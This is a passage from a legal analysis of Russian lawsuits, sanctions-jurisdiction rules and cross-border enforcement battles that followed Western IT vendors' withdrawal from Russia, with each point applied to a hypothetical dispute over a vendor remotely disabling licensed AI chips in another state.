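Russian customers mainly sued for their money back. *The Withdrawal from The Russian Market Has Resulted in Multimillion-Dollar Lawsuits*, by the Russian law firm Lidings, describes dozens of claims in 2022 and 2023 against Russian units of Microsoft, IBM, Dell and the two Hewlett-Packard companies. Most claimants had paid in advance for technical support that then stopped. Lidings cites a newspaper's count of more than 4.7 billion roubles (roughly $50 million at late-2023 exchange rates) awarded against foreign IT companies.

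The legal basis was usually unjust enrichment, which means keeping money without a right to it. A customer won if it proved that it had paid in advance and that the vendor had not performed, unless the vendor showed that it had provided the service or returned the money. In case A40-295093/2022, three levels of court ordered HP's Russian unit to pay 10.9 million roubles to the company Complit. They also noted that HP's owner came from an "unfriendly" state, Russia's official term for countries that have sanctioned it, and that HP had stopped performing for political reasons. The claim would probably have succeeded without those remarks, since courts in most countries would order a refund for a service that the customer never received.

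Gazprombank won such a refund. The bank had a support contract with Microsoft from September 2021 to September 2022, but Microsoft stopped performing it in April 2022. Three years later a court awarded the bank $887,000 plus $62,000 in interest, dev.ua reports. The award returned money paid for support but did not cover business the bank might have lost without it. If the private company in State B had paid in advance for a year of chip licences, a claim of this kind would recover the payment for the unused months, but not the $1.25 billion cost of replacing the company's 40,000 chips.

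Claims against Microsoft's main Russian company continued after the 2023 count. Customers sued it for 34.7 million roubles in 2022, 170 million in 2023, 26.6 million in 2024 and 110 million in the first part of 2025, about 341 million in all (www1.ru, 2025). The company itself filed for bankruptcy, and a Moscow court declared it bankrupt on 14 April 2026 (Meduza's *Moscow court declares Microsoft’s Russian subsidiary bankrupt*, 2026). Its creditors had claimed just over 291 million roubles by then. In October the liquidator tried to auction assets valued at nearly 4 billion roubles, but nobody bid (Sostav's *Суд на полгода продлил конкурсное производство в российском юрлице Microsoft*, 2026).

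Some of the money claims are against Russian customers. In 2024 SAP's Russian office sold more than 2 billion roubles of unpaid customer debts, at a large discount, to a Russian company called Legat. Rusbankrot's *The Rosatom and T-Plus Structures Are Required to Pay* reports that Legat then sued Atomenergoprom, part of the state nuclear company Rosatom, for 571.2 million roubles and the energy company T Plus for 74.3 million. The Atomenergoprom claim concerns software used until mid-2022. A vendor that leaves a country does not automatically lose the right to be paid for what it supplied before leaving, so B's chip owners might still owe money for licences they had already used.

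### Russian courts for sanctions disputes

Software contracts often send disputes to a foreign court or to arbitration. Article 248.1 of Russia's procedure code for commercial courts, in force since 2020, gives Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes that arise from foreign sanctions, which lets Russian parties avoid such clauses. An English judge quoted by WorldECR (2025) described its purpose as letting sanctioned parties sue in Russia "even if they have contracted to litigate or arbitrate elsewhere". Article 248.2 lets a Russian court forbid the other side from continuing a case abroad.

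A dispute over coal-handling equipment at Murmansk port shows how much this can change the result. Lester (2026) explains in *Russian court rejects EU sanctions defence in damages claim* that Port Lavna paid two EU companies €8.8 million in advance in 2019. The EU banned the equipment in April 2022, and the companies neither finished the work nor returned the money. Port Lavna went to arbitration and lost, but Russian courts refused to recognise the award, took jurisdiction under Article 248.1, set aside the Dutch law governing the contract, and ordered the companies to pay the €8.8 million as damages.

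Russia's Supreme Court confirmed much of this approach in a review of sanctions cases. A law firm summarised the review in *Legal implications for businesses of countersanctions violations* (2026), published in June on the website of the Association of European Businesses. Three parts of the review would matter to a chip vendor if B's courts took the same approach.

The Supreme Court accepts foreign sanctions as force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing a contract, only if they "objectively prevent performance". Its examples are a broker and a bank whose transactions were blocked by sanctions. A vendor that ended support voluntarily in March 2022 could not meet this test. One that stopped in 2024 because of the EU ban has a better argument, but the Murmansk court had refused weeks earlier to treat EU sanctions as a defence. Even a successful plea would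 normally excuse a vendor only from paying damages, and would not let it keep money for support it never gave.

Russian courts can hear a sanctions dispute despite an arbitration clause, and when they review a foreign award, they presume that arbitrators from "unfriendly" states are biased. A vendor's standard terms may therefore give it little protection in B if B passes a law like Article 248.1.

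The Supreme Court also allows compulsory licences, which let someone use a patented or copyrighted work without the owner's permission, if the owner abuses its rights or acts in clear bad faith. The rule grew out of a dispute over an American medicine in short supply in Russia, but B could adopt a similar rule for chip firmware. A compulsory licence could then make it lawful in B for engineers to copy and alter the firmware to remove the lock. It would not restart the chips, because they need a file signed with A's private key and no court in B can produce that signature.

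### Taking the judgments abroad

A judgment from B's courts is worth little if the vendor has no assets in B. Claimants may then pursue the vendor's local subsidiary. ALRUD's *Russia Sanctions Litigation* (2026) reports that Russia's Supreme Court twice restricted such claims in 2025, in cases about the American banks Citibank and J.P. Morgan, but that lower courts have since resumed granting some of them. Otherwise, claimants must persuade a court in another country to enforce the judgment.

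The cases involving Google are the fullest test of the legal consequences, although none is about withdrawn business software. Some arose because Google closed Russian broadcasters' YouTube channels to comply with sanctions. Others come from the bankruptcy of Google's Russian subsidiary, whose liquidator is trying to recover money that the subsidiary paid to other Google companies.

The broadcasters won Russian judgments with penalties that grew to absurd sums, as the title of King's College London's *English High Court restrains enforcement of a 1.85 octillion Russian judgment* suggests. Google argued in London that the broadcasters had broken their agreements on where to settle disputes. They replied that Google had accepted Russia's jurisdiction by taking part in the Russian cases. On 22 January 2025 the High Court sided with Google and barred the broadcasters from enforcing the judgments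 outside Russia, according to Clifford Chance's *English High Court Grants Anti-Enforcement Injunction* (2025). By then the Russian authorities had seized more than £51 million of Google's assets in Russia.

South African courts have been more receptive, but only at a preliminary stage. In June 2024 one broadcaster obtained an order attaching Google's shares and trademarks there, which stops Google from disposing of them while the case continues (Mpofu, 2024, *Russian channel NFPT wins court order to attach Google's shares, trademarks*). In August 2025 the liquidator got a similar order for a claim of about 10 billion roubles. Rusbankrot's *The South African Court Upheld the Decision of the Russian Arbitration Court* presents this as recognition of the Russian ruling, but ALRUD more carefully calls the South African orders freezing orders, not enforcement decisions.

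European courts have also frozen Google's assets, with mixed results. In June 2026 the liquidator attached €105 million in Belgium over a dividend that Google's Russian company had paid in 2021, probably the same payment as in the South African claim. A Brussels judge lifted the attachment on 16 October. *Un tribunal bruxellois libère 105 millions d'euros de Google* (Cambier, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that Google could plainly pay, and that any doubt about recovery arose only because the claim itself was contestable.

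On 25 November a bailiff served Google France with a new attachment for €1.9 billion (Boursorama's *Litige entre Google et sa filiale russe* (2026)). The Russian company is still asking French courts to recognise the underlying judgment. That judgment may be the March 2026 ruling in which a Moscow court ordered Google Ireland to pay 101.6 billion roubles plus 58.5 billion in interest (РАПСИ's *Google France получила уведомление об аресте €1,9 млрд* (2026)). The total is roughly €1.8 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates.

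Countries on better terms with Russia may be more willing to enforce its judgments. ALRUD lists the United Arab Emirates and China among those that increasingly do so. In India, the Bombay High Court has granted temporary relief to a Russian company seeking recognition of a judgment based on Article 248.1, but has not yet decided the case. A vendor that disabled B's chips might therefore face claims in any country friendly to B where the vendor had assets.

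### What Russia argued against other states

Russia has long maintained that sanctions are unlawful without the UN Security Council's approval. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that a Moscow court has also cited the UN General Assembly's 1965 declaration against intervention, in a case where Russian prosecutors wanted to stop an arbitration that the German energy company Wintershall Dea had brought against Russia. The court reasoned that foreign sanctions cannot affect the rights of Russian companies inside Russia. It threatened Wintershall Dea, its lawyers and the arbitrators with a €7.5 billion penalty if the arbitration continued.

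No international court appears to have ruled on the software cutoff. Russia would have had trouble arguing that it was unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice did not treat American economic pressure on Nicaragua as intervention, and Western governments could add that they were pressing Russia to end an unlawful invasion, which Russia had no right to choose. B would have a stronger argument than Russia that it was free to make its choice if it had left the AI treaty lawfully.

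Trade law would not have helped Russia much either. The EU could rely on the security exception that Russia used successfully against Ukraine in 2019, and the emergency behind that ruling has since become much more serious.

Foreign states are generally immune from being sued in national courts over acts of government, so Russian claimants have pursued companies instead. In December 2025 Russia's central bank filed a claim in a Russian court for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $230 billion, against Euroclear, the Belgian company that holds most of the bank's frozen reserves. ALRUD calls the lawsuit a "direct legal countermeasure", but under the Articles on State Responsibility it is a countermeasure only if Russia breaks an obligation to another state by bringing it.

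### How close the case is to disabled chips

A could cite the Russian case to defend a licence lapse. Many governments restricted technology services to Russia, evidently thinking they could lawfully stop supplying another country's companies. Microsoft's refusal to renew licences is the closest match, although it was a company's decision rather than a state's. The EU's ban on updates was a public act, but it left the old versions running, whereas a chip stops working if its licence isn't renewed.

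The case gives A much less support for a disabling command. Most installed software kept working. Rusbankrot cites an estimate that Russian companies had replaced only about 15 per cent of their SAP systems by September 2025. Cloud customers lost working services, but these often ran on computers outside Russia. Amazon, for instance, said it had no data centres there. A's command, by contrast, would stop processors that are in B and belong to the customers.

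Russia had also invaded Ukraine before the cutoff began, and the ban on force is a duty owed to every state. If any of the restrictions broke an obligation towards Russia, the governments responsible could try to defend them as countermeasures, although it is unsettled whether states other than the victim may take these. A has no such defence against a state that has only left a treaty.
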